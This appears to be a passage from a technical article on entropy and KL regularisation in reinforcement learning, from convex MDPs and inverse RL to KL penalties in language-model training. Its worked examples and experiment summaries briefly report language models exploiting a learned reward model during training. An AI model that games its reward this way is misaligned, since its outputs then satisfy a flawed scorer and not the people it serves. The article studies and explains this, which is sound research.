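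Each action leads to its own room here, so the entropy of the states equals the entropy of the choice. The two entropies differ if there are two hallways and the agent is equally likely to start in either. A policy that goes left from the first and right from the second never randomises, yet it reaches each room half the time and has a visitation entropy of 0.693. A policy that goes left from both has a visitation entropy of 0. This is the "exclusive or" ranking again, which neither standard rewards nor regularisers on action probabilities can produce.

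The example also shows why visitation entropy is not a sum of separate scores for each step. Going left from the first hallway helps if the policy goes right from the second, but not if it goes left there too, even though no run passes through both. H(d) is the average of −ln d(s) over the agent's visits, but the amount for each visit depends on d, and therefore on everything else the policy does.

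### Convex MDPs

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of such goals. In a convex MDP, the agent minimises a convex function f of the occupancies. Maximising a concave function F, such as the visitation entropy, is equivalent to minimising the convex function −F. A standard reward is the special case in which f is linear.

The class includes imitation, where the agent keeps its occupancies close to an expert's. It also includes limits on how often an agent visits a state. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example that subtracts a squared penalty when a state's share of visits leaves a permitted range. If the left room has a reward of 1, the right room has 0, and the agent should go left at most 60 per cent of the time, a penalty of weight 5 gives

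p − 5(p − 0.6)²

for any p above 0.6. The best policy goes left 70 per cent of the time, so the penalty discourages breaking the limit without ruling it out.

The same paper includes a version of entropy computed from the total visits to each group of states and actions. This partly addresses the earlier objection that an entropy bonus depends on how many actions do the same thing, because the designer can put duplicates in one group.

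Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some convex MDPs, no stationary reward has the same set of optimal policies as the original objective. The two-room example is one such MDP, because flipping a fair coin is its only optimal policy and no standard reward can make a random policy the only optimal one.

### Training on a reward that keeps changing

Their second result is that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can still solve these problems if the reward changes during training. As with the opponent who chose the reward for an entropy bonus, the convex conjugate turns the problem into a game. A "cost player" sets the reward and a "policy player" responds. In one version of the method, each round has four steps:

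1. Average the occupancies of all the policies trained so far.
2. Set the reward for each state to the slope of F at that average. For visitation entropy this is −ln d(s) − 1, so rarely visited states pay more.
3. Train a policy that maximises this reward, which is fixed for the round.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and start again.

After the last round, the method returns the average. This version is equivalent to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method that repeatedly moves towards the best point under a linear approximation of the objective. Hazan and colleagues had already used that algorithm to maximise visitation entropy, giving each new policy a fixed weight and shrinking the weights of earlier policies.

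In the two-room example, suppose the first policy goes left with probability 0.8, which gives an entropy of 0.500. The table leaves out the −1 in the reward because it is the same for both rooms.

| Round | Reward for left | Reward for right | New policy | New average (left, right) | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.223 | 1.609 | Always right | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.916 | 0.511 | Always left | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.673 |
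| 3 | 0.511 | 0.916 | Always right | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.799 | 0.598 | Always left | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.686 |

Every new policy is deterministic and has an entropy of 0, so stopping with the latest one would be a mistake. To use the average, the agent can either pick one of the five policies at random before each run and follow it throughout, or use the single stationary policy with the same occupancies, which goes left with probability 0.56.

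A player's average regret is how much worse it did per round than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues show that the average policy falls short of the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. For suitable algorithms, both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, so four times as many rounds halve this bound.

The guarantees can be very loose. Entropy has an infinite slope at zero probability, so Hazan and colleagues smooth it slightly before applying their theorem. For two states and an error of 0.1, their bound guarantees this accuracy only after about 340,000 rounds, whereas the first round in the table is within 0.02 of the maximum.

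The title *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* echoes the paper by Silver and colleagues, and Satinder Singh co-wrote both. The title is accurate about training, because the agent only ever has to maximise a reward, but it conflicts with the convex MDP paper's first result if read as a claim about what rewards can express. The designer needs F to calculate each new reward, which also depends on the policies trained so far. Freezing the reward at the optimum fails here for the same reason it did with the entropy bonus.

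### Action regularisers as functions of occupancies

Convex MDPs put no limit on how F combines different states. Subramani and colleagues prove in two steps that objectives whose regularisers score action probabilities one state at a time are also functions of the occupancies.

Their Proposition B.16 shows that if two policies produce the same probability distribution over runs, they have the same action probabilities in every state they reach. States they never reach add nothing to the regularised value, so the two policies have equal values. For any regulariser, the value therefore depends only on the distribution over runs.

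Two stationary policies have the same distribution over runs exactly when they have the same occupancies, so any function of the distribution is also a function of the occupancies, and vice versa. Theorem 3.3 shows that these functions are exactly as expressive as arbitrary functions of the expected returns from several standard rewards. This is because the expected returns are the occupancies if each transition has its own reward function, which gives 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. A grid with 100 squares and four actions would need 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 reward functions.

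Subramani and colleagues suspect that no method can optimise objectives this general in every case. An arbitrary function can have many local peaks, and the entropy penalty in their example produces two. With rewards of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and a penalty of weight 1, the value of taking the first action with probability p is p − H(p). This value falls until p reaches 0.269, then rises. A learner that starts at p = 0.2 and follows the slope upward ends up always taking the second action, which has a value of 0, although always taking the first has a value of 1.

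Every local maximum of a concave function of the occupancies is also a global maximum. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties give objectives of this kind. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes these problems as having "hidden convexity", meaning that they are generally not convex in the policy but become convex in the occupancies. Visitation entropy is also concave in the occupancies but not in the policy. Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which averaging two policies' action probabilities produces a lower entropy than the average of their entropies, which averaging their occupancies can't do.

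Even concave objectives can take more data than a standard reward. For one version of their method, Zahavy and colleagues find that reaching an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² if the cost player is given the true occupancies. If it must estimate them from fresh runs each time, the number rises to 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times the data instead of four. They conjecture that reusing old data would remove the difference.

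### One run or many

The fair coin's visitation entropy of 0.693 is calculated from state visits averaged over many runs. In any single run, the agent enters one room and stays there, so the entropy of the states it visits is 0.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two objectives that this average conceals. The infinite-trials objective averages the visits over all possible runs and then applies F. The finite-trials objective applies F to the visits from n actual runs and then takes the expected score:

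infinite trials: F(E[dₙ])

finite trials: E[F(dₙ)]

where dₙ is the share of visits to each state in the n runs. For a standard reward the two are equal, because F is linear. For entropy, which is concave, the finite-trials score can't be higher than the infinite-trials one. Here is the fair coin's expected score in the two-room example:

| Number of runs | Expected entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.347 |
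| 3 | 0.477 |
| 10 | 0.640 |
| No limit | 0.693 |

With two runs, for instance, the agent has a 50% chance of visiting both rooms and scoring 0.693, and otherwise it scores 0. With one run, every policy scores 0, so the coin has no advantage.

If the agent can move between states during a run, the two objectives can have quite different best policies. Mutti and colleagues tested this in a three-state environment with runs of six steps. The best single-run policy was deterministic and used memory to divide its time equally among the states in every run. The best infinite-trials policy randomised in all three states, so it divided its time unevenly in some runs. With three rooms in a row, for example, an agent that spends two steps in each must remember whether it has just arrived or should move on.

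The single-run objective scores a complete run, so some deterministic policy is always optimal for it. Mutti and colleagues build a larger MDP in which each state is the whole history so far. The objective becomes an ordinary reward in this MDP, equal to F of the visits at the end of the run and 0 before that. A reward that depends on the history can therefore express the single-run objective. No score for complete runs can express the infinite-trials objective, because it ranks the coin above both rooms.

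The larger MDP quickly becomes enormous, since three states and 20 steps already give about 3.5 billion possible sequences of states. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) track only the discounted visits accumulated so far and choose each action by tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. They also prove that in some discounted problems, policies that change with time beat every stationary policy, and policies that use the history do better still.

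Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from using an infinite-trials policy for only n runs by a quantity that grows with the length of a run and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A designer who pools data from thousands of simulated runs can probably ignore this loss, but one who sends a single robot to survey a building should use the single-run objective.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler method for single runs, in which a language-model agent is penalised each time it sees an observation it has already seen in that run. Computing this reward requires only a memory of past observations, but it measures coverage rather than entropy. In a run of ten steps through two rooms, a split of nine and one receives the same penalty as a split of five and five because both contain eight repeats, although their entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 respectively.

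### Whether visiting more states is the aim

One reason to add visitation entropy to an ordinary reward is robustness. Ashlag and colleagues prove that the resulting objective equals, apart from a constant, the agent's worst-case return when an opponent picks the reward from a set in response to how often the agent visits each state overall.

Researchers trained agents on a robotic manipulation task and then put an obstacle in the way of the best path. The agent trained with visitation entropy often got round it because it had learned several routes. An ordinary entropy bonus tends to add variation around one route, which helps little if something blocks that route. The advantage of visitation entropy shrank when the researchers used fewer runs to evaluate the policy during training, as one would expect, since visitation entropy is hard to estimate from a few runs.

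Wide coverage can also lead the agent into unsafe states. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out that earlier methods which exploit the convexity of the entropy objective but ignore constraints can't guarantee that the agent stays within safety or resource limits.

Visitation entropy can even discourage an agent from learning about its environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a problem much like the two-room example, except that the agent doesn't know which of two possible worlds it is in. One action is a test that always leads to the left room in one world and always to the right room in the other, so taking it once tells the agent which world it is in. The other action leads to a random room in both worlds, so it reveals nothing.

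If the agent takes the test with probability p, its visitation entropy in either world, now counting the starting state, is

h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2)

where h(x) is the entropy of a choice made with probability x. With γ = 0.9, never taking the test scores 0.949 and always taking it scores 0.325. The best policy therefore always takes the uninformative action. This concerns what the final policy finds out in a run, and an agent may still have learned which world it is in during training.

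Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total of information gained about which world is real always ranks a policy above a strictly less informative one, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability. The reward at each step is the change in the agent's beliefs, so it depends on the history of the run but not directly on how widely the agent spreads its visits across states.

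## Whether the regulariser belongs to the goal: learned rewards and language models

A designer who rewards an agent for visiting many states can usually say whether coverage is the aim or a means to something else. It is harder to say whether a regulariser is part of the goal when the reward is learned from people, because the learning method may already assume one. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, often does. Language-model training adds a KL penalty to a reward learned from human judgements, and researchers disagree about the penalty's purpose.

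### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Suppose an observer watches someone choose between the same two actions 1,000 times, and the person takes the first action 731 times. Someone who simply maximised expected reward would mix the actions only if both had the same reward. If the observer assumed the person was doing this, the observer would have to conclude that the person is indifferent between them.

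Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes instead that the demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes the method as picking the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely under this assumption. How often the person takes the worse action then indicates how much worse it is. With τ = 1, the softmax rule gives the first action a probability of 0.731 when its reward is higher by 1, so an observer who sees the person choose it that often infers a gap of 1.

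The observer can find this reward by trial and error. They guess a reward, work out the best regularised policy for it, and compare that policy's occupancies with the demonstrator's. They raise an action's reward if the demonstrator takes it more often than the policy does, and lower it if the demonstrator takes it less often. In the example, the predicted count for the first action is 500 when the rewards are equal, so the observer raises that action's reward until the predicted count reaches 731.

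Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a version that chooses the reward for which the demonstrator's regularised value is closest to the best possible. With rewards of 1 and 0, the demonstrator and the best policy both have a value of 1.313, so the shortfall is zero. The shortfall is 0.111 with equal rewards and 0.273 with rewards of 3 and 0. They prove that, with unlimited data, this version and maximum likelihood give the same answer.

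An observer can infer only the ratio of the reward to the temperature from behaviour. Rewards of 10 and 0 with τ = 10 also give a probability of 0.731. The inferred reward therefore has a definite meaning only together with the regulariser the observer assumed.

### What a policy determines

Even with τ known, a policy doesn't determine a unique reward. Let V(s) be the best regularised value available from state s. With the bonus frozen at the optimum, r(s,a) − τ ln π(a|s) came to V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]. Rearranging gives

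r(s,a) = τ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The observer knows π but not V, so any function f of the state could be substituted for V. The first term alone makes π the best policy for a learner with an entropy bonus, as does the reward designed for a target policy. The terms that contain f are potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Cao and colleagues proved that, when the environment is known, the rewards consistent with π differ only by such shaping.

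A grid with 100 squares and four actions has 400 rewards. The policy has three independent probabilities per square, or 300 numbers, which leaves one free number per square. Setting these free numbers to zero gives r = τ ln π, which is the policy on a logarithmic scale. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the observer allows every reward of this form, inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the demonstrations. An inferred reward can contain information beyond the policy only if the observer restricts the reward's form.

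### Choosing among the compatible rewards

The free numbers make no difference while the environment stays the same, but they can matter a great deal when it changes. For example, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the agent that can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1 leaves with probability 0.648 at each step. An observer who sets f to zero infers rewards of −0.043 for leaving and −0.104 for staying, which produce the same policy.

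Suppose that staying also ends the episode. With the true rewards, the best regularised policy leaves with probability 0.99995, because the agent can no longer leave later. With the inferred rewards, the probability is 0.648. The demonstrator often stayed because it could leave a step later, so the inferred reward for staying is nearly as high as the one for leaving. If the observer had set f to −1 in that state, the inferred reward would also have reproduced the original behaviour, but in the new environment the agent would leave only about once in 4,400 tries.

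Recent work on identification therefore adds a rule for choosing one reward. Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to change over time and look for the one that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy. They prove that it finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a least-squares criterion that gives more weight to the states and actions the demonstrator visits often. Belomestny and colleagues describe the result as one representative of the compatible rewards, since no one can tell from the data whether it is the demonstrator's own.

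Other results concern how much data the observer needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as distance travelled or fuel used. They bound the avoidable divergence between the demonstrator's runs and the learner's, and with n demonstrations this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier bounds shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many demonstrations halves those bounds but cuts the new one to a quarter.

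### Removing the regulariser afterwards

Suppose the observer infers rewards of 1 and 0 from the 731 choices and gives them to a learner without an entropy bonus. The learner will take the first action every time, since the second earns less reward. More data wouldn't help, because the inferred reward is already exactly right for the regularised objective.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the demonstrator took the second action 269 times. A beginner at chess might find the better of two moves 73 per cent of the time, and a diner might order a favourite dish just as often. If someone offered to always pick the better move or the favourite dish for them, the beginner would presumably accept and the diner would refuse. The entropy term models the beginner's mistakes, so the designer should drop it, but it represents the diner's liking for variety, so a learner that drops it has the wrong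 goal. The designer can't tell the two cases apart from the 1,000 recorded choices, but could do so from the response to the offer.

### The penalty in language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and a language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Let x be a prompt, y a complete response and π_ref the language model before this last stage. For each prompt, training maximises

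E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

If the whole response counts as a single action, this is the KL-penalised choice from earlier sections, and its optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Treating the whole response as the action, or each token (the word or piece of a word that the model adds at each step), makes little difference. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log(π/π_ref) is a sum over tokens, and the penalty on the response is the undiscounted sum of the penalties on its tokens.

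One can read the penalty as a guard against errors in the learned reward. A reward model is trained on a limited set of responses and may give high scores to bad text unlike any of them. Penalising the language model for moving away from π_ref keeps it where the scores are more reliable. The penalty can also protect abilities that the reward model doesn't measure, such as writing grammatically.

The other reading is that people want a particular distribution of responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue for this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In the earlier example, the reference policy took the worse of two actions nine times in ten, the rewards were 0 and 1, and β was 1. The prior odds are therefore 9 to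 1 in favour of the worse action. The evidence multiplies the better action's side by e, so the odds become 9 to 2.718 and the better action has a probability of 0.232, as before.

On this view, defining a language model's target distribution and approximating it are two separate stages of design. Korbak and colleagues claim that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one response was truly the best, we still wouldn't want a model that produced only that response. They acknowledge that the penalty can be absorbed into a policy-dependent reward, r + β ln(π_ref/π), but they regard this as a redescription that doesn't explain why the penalty is there.

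They argue mainly that maximising reward without the penalty makes models repetitive and less fluent, whereas some methods that aren't reinforcement learning work well by minimising a divergence from a target distribution. This is good evidence that the divergence helps, but it doesn't show that anyone wants the distribution for its own sake, because a guard against errors would help too. The Bayesian formula doesn't show this either, since it holds for any objective with a KL penalty, whatever the designer's reason for adding it.

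They also concede that in translation or summarisation, people may care only about the single best output. They reply that a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty and combine several samples into a better answer. These benefits are real, but in both cases the distribution is a means to accurate answers. Their claim is more convincing for open-ended requests, such as a nightly bedtime story, where the user doesn't want the same story each time, even if it is the best one.

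### The reward inside a language model

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It starts by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

r(x,y) = β ln[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x)

The method also assumes that people compare responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

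P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁)))

Both responses answer the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels in the difference, which then depends only on the probabilities of the two responses under the trained and reference models. The designer can therefore adjust the language model directly to best predict people's comparisons, without computing Z(x) or training on a reward.

After training, β ln(π/π_ref) is a fixed number for each prompt and response, and in that sense it is a standard reward for complete responses. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the trained probabilities are 0.768 and 0.232, and the formula gives rewards of −0.159 and 0.841, which are the original rewards of 0 and 1 minus 0.159. The amount subtracted is β ln Z(x), which can differ from prompt to prompt, so the formula's rewards for responses to different prompts aren't comparable.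 This constant is the one-step version of the free number in each state.

But this reward is for a learner that also has the KL penalty. The trained model is the best policy for such a learner, while a learner that maximises the reward alone picks the response whose probability training increased by the largest factor. Suppose training doubles the probability of an ordinary response from 0.1 to 0.2, and raises the probability of a strange response from one in a trillion to one in a billion. Their rewards are 0.69β and 6.9β. An unregularised learner would choose the strange response every time, although the trained model almost never writes it.

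The comparisons also leave β undetermined. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ 73.1 per cent of the time, the difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model is 1. Suppose these are the only two responses and the reference model is equally likely to write either. With β = 1, the optimal model writes y₁ 73.1 per cent of the time, which happens to match how often people prefer it. With β = 0.1, it writes y₁ 99.995 per cent of the time. Both models are optimal for the same judgements, so the designer has to choose β on some other basis.

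### Evidence that the penalty is a guard

If the penalty mainly guards against a flawed reward, keeping the policy close to the reference model should matter more than keeping it random. Çağatan and Akgün tested something close to this by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Because longer responses can accumulate more entropy, they divided the bonus by the response's length.

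At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with a KL penalty worked well. With the entropy bonus, models of all three sizes quickly began to exploit the reward model, whatever the bonus's weight. Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ made training stable for the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well without the bonus. The medium-sized model failed with all six weights and never improved on its starting point, even at half that learning rate.

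Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the two terms respond when a model drifts. The KL penalty grows and pulls the model back, whereas the entropy bonus gives more reward to a response as it becomes less likely. To test this, they reversed the sign of the bonus so that it penalised entropy. The smallest model then trained well even at the higher learning rate, but the middle one still failed, so the entropy bonus is probably only part of the cause. They ran each setting once, on a single task, so the middle model's odd behaviour remains unexplained.

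The KL penalty splits into an entropy bonus and the ordinary reward β ln π_ref. The unstable runs were the ones with only the entropy bonus. So β ln π_ref, which a standard reward can express, may well be the part of the penalty that protects against a bad reward model. Training with β ln π_ref and no entropy bonus would test this more directly.

Older evidence also suggests that something other than a penalty can provide the protection. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that, at the same distance from the reference model, an explicit KL penalty gave a higher learned reward than stopping training early, but no higher true reward. If early stopping is an adequate substitute, the penalty looks more like a tool than a statement of what people want.

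### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

The KL penalty is too expensive to compute exactly for long responses, so engineers estimate it from the tokens the model actually writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares two common estimates for a token:

K1 = ln(π/π_ref)

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref)

The two estimates have the same average, because π_ref/π averages to 1 over tokens drawn from π. Engineers can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which training reduces directly. As with the policy-dependent bonus, subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, but adding it to the loss has no effect on average.

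Adding K3 to the loss is the usual choice in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. Its average gradient for a token is

−Σ π_ref ∇ ln π, summed over tokens

This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), whereas the intended penalty is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the optimum under a forward penalty. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and β = 1, the best policy takes the better action with probability 0.316 under the forward penalty and 0.232 under the reverse penalty. For a designer who sees the penalty as part of the goal, this implementation therefore optimises a different goal from the intended one.

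The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Training was often unstable with K1 in the loss, and it collapsed with K3 in the reward. It was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward did better. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss for the Qwen model by an average of 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions unlike the training problems, and for the Llama model by 16 and 4 per cent.

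In both stable arrangements, lower values of β led to higher scores. The penalty was more useful when the model learned from responses written by earlier versions of itself, as often happens in large training runs. Training was then unstable without a penalty but stable with a weight of only 0.005. This fits the view that the penalty is a training aid, at least when a program can check the answers. But the final scores were average accuracies, which don't measure variety, so they aren't evidence against including the penalty for the sake of variety.

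Some recipes drop the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites two from 2025, by Zichen Liu and colleagues and by Qiying Yu and colleagues, and says they do so because the penalty is too conservative for models that write out long chains of reasoning. The penalty is also less needed when a checker marks answers right or wrong, because the checker has fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model.

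### What happens to variety

The same paper describes a drawback of training on right and wrong answers. Models become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in at least one of many attempts, and sometimes they do worse on that second measure than the model they started from. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 50 per cent of the time. Its chance of solving either problem at least once in eight attempts is 99.6 per cent. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 100 per cent and lowers it on the second to 20 per cent, its average success rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts falls to 91.6 per cent.

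A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this loss of variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps declining without the penalty, and that adding it preserves some variety if the original model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a model that could solve database problems in five styles mostly used one of them after training with a reverse KL penalty, judging by 32 sampled responses to each question. A forward KL penalty preserved much more of the variety.

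GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself is often to blame. From the formula for π*, the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses satisfies

ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a difference in reward of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If the rewards are equal, the ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. So if the reference model strongly favours one of two correct answers, the optimal model does too.

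They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because the optimum keeps the original ratio between the answers. It shouldn't eliminate an answer that had a reasonable probability, and it should never reverse the original preference. The way the models learn must be partly responsible. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* supports this, describing the KL term as merely opposing a pressure towards collapse that comes from maximising expected return.

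Another possible cause is that a model can't reach the ideal optimum and ends up with a different policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One policy produces valid outputs 93 per cent of the time and keeps them in their original proportions. Another is valid 98 per cent of the time but produces the same output 88 per cent of the time. The regularised objective ranks the varied policy higher when β is above about 0.064 and the repetitive one higher when β is below that, because under a weak penalty a small gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety.

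GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward. They choose the good response z that the reference model favours most, and give every good response y the reward of z plus

β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

This cancels the part of the KL penalty that favours common responses and leaves the entropy bonus, so the optimum makes all good responses equally likely. If the reference model writes one correct answer nine times as often as another, then with β = 0.01 an extra reward of only 0.022 for the rarer answer makes the two equally likely. With this change, many of the runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

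They also tried it on open-ended chat requests, scoring the trained model's responses with a second reward model. The average score was 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, compared with 1.28 for a similar method without the change. A target that favours variety may also protect somewhat against overfitting to one reward model, which makes the two readings of the penalty harder to separate in practice.

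### Telling the two readings apart

A designer could test whether the penalty belongs to the goal by improving the reward and checking whether the penalty still helps. If the penalty only guards against errors in the reward, the best value of β should fall towards zero as the reward becomes more accurate. Some penalty should remain worthwhile even with a perfect reward, as Korbak and colleagues claim, if it expresses a preference about the distribution of responses. The recipes that drop the penalty for checkable answers fit the first prediction.

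The complaints about lost variety are weaker evidence for the second than they seem. Someone who asks for eight solutions and keeps any that works wants variety because it makes success more likely. A reward for the whole batch can express that preference, and if the model can see its earlier attempts, it can try something different each time without randomising.

A cleaner test is to ask people to choose between two models whose individual responses they rate equally highly, one that always gives the same response to a prompt and one that varies its responses. If the penalty is only a guard, people who know the ratings are sound should have no preference. If they prefer the varied model even when they will see only one response, they care about the distribution itself. The comparisons used to train reward models can't reveal this, because each is between two single responses.

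Even then, the KL penalty might encode the wrong preference. When a user asks for 1 or 2 at random, they presumably want each half the time, but a KL penalty favours the reference model's proportions. People could compare batches that mix the responses in different proportions, which would show whether they want the original mixture, an even one, or just fewer repeats.
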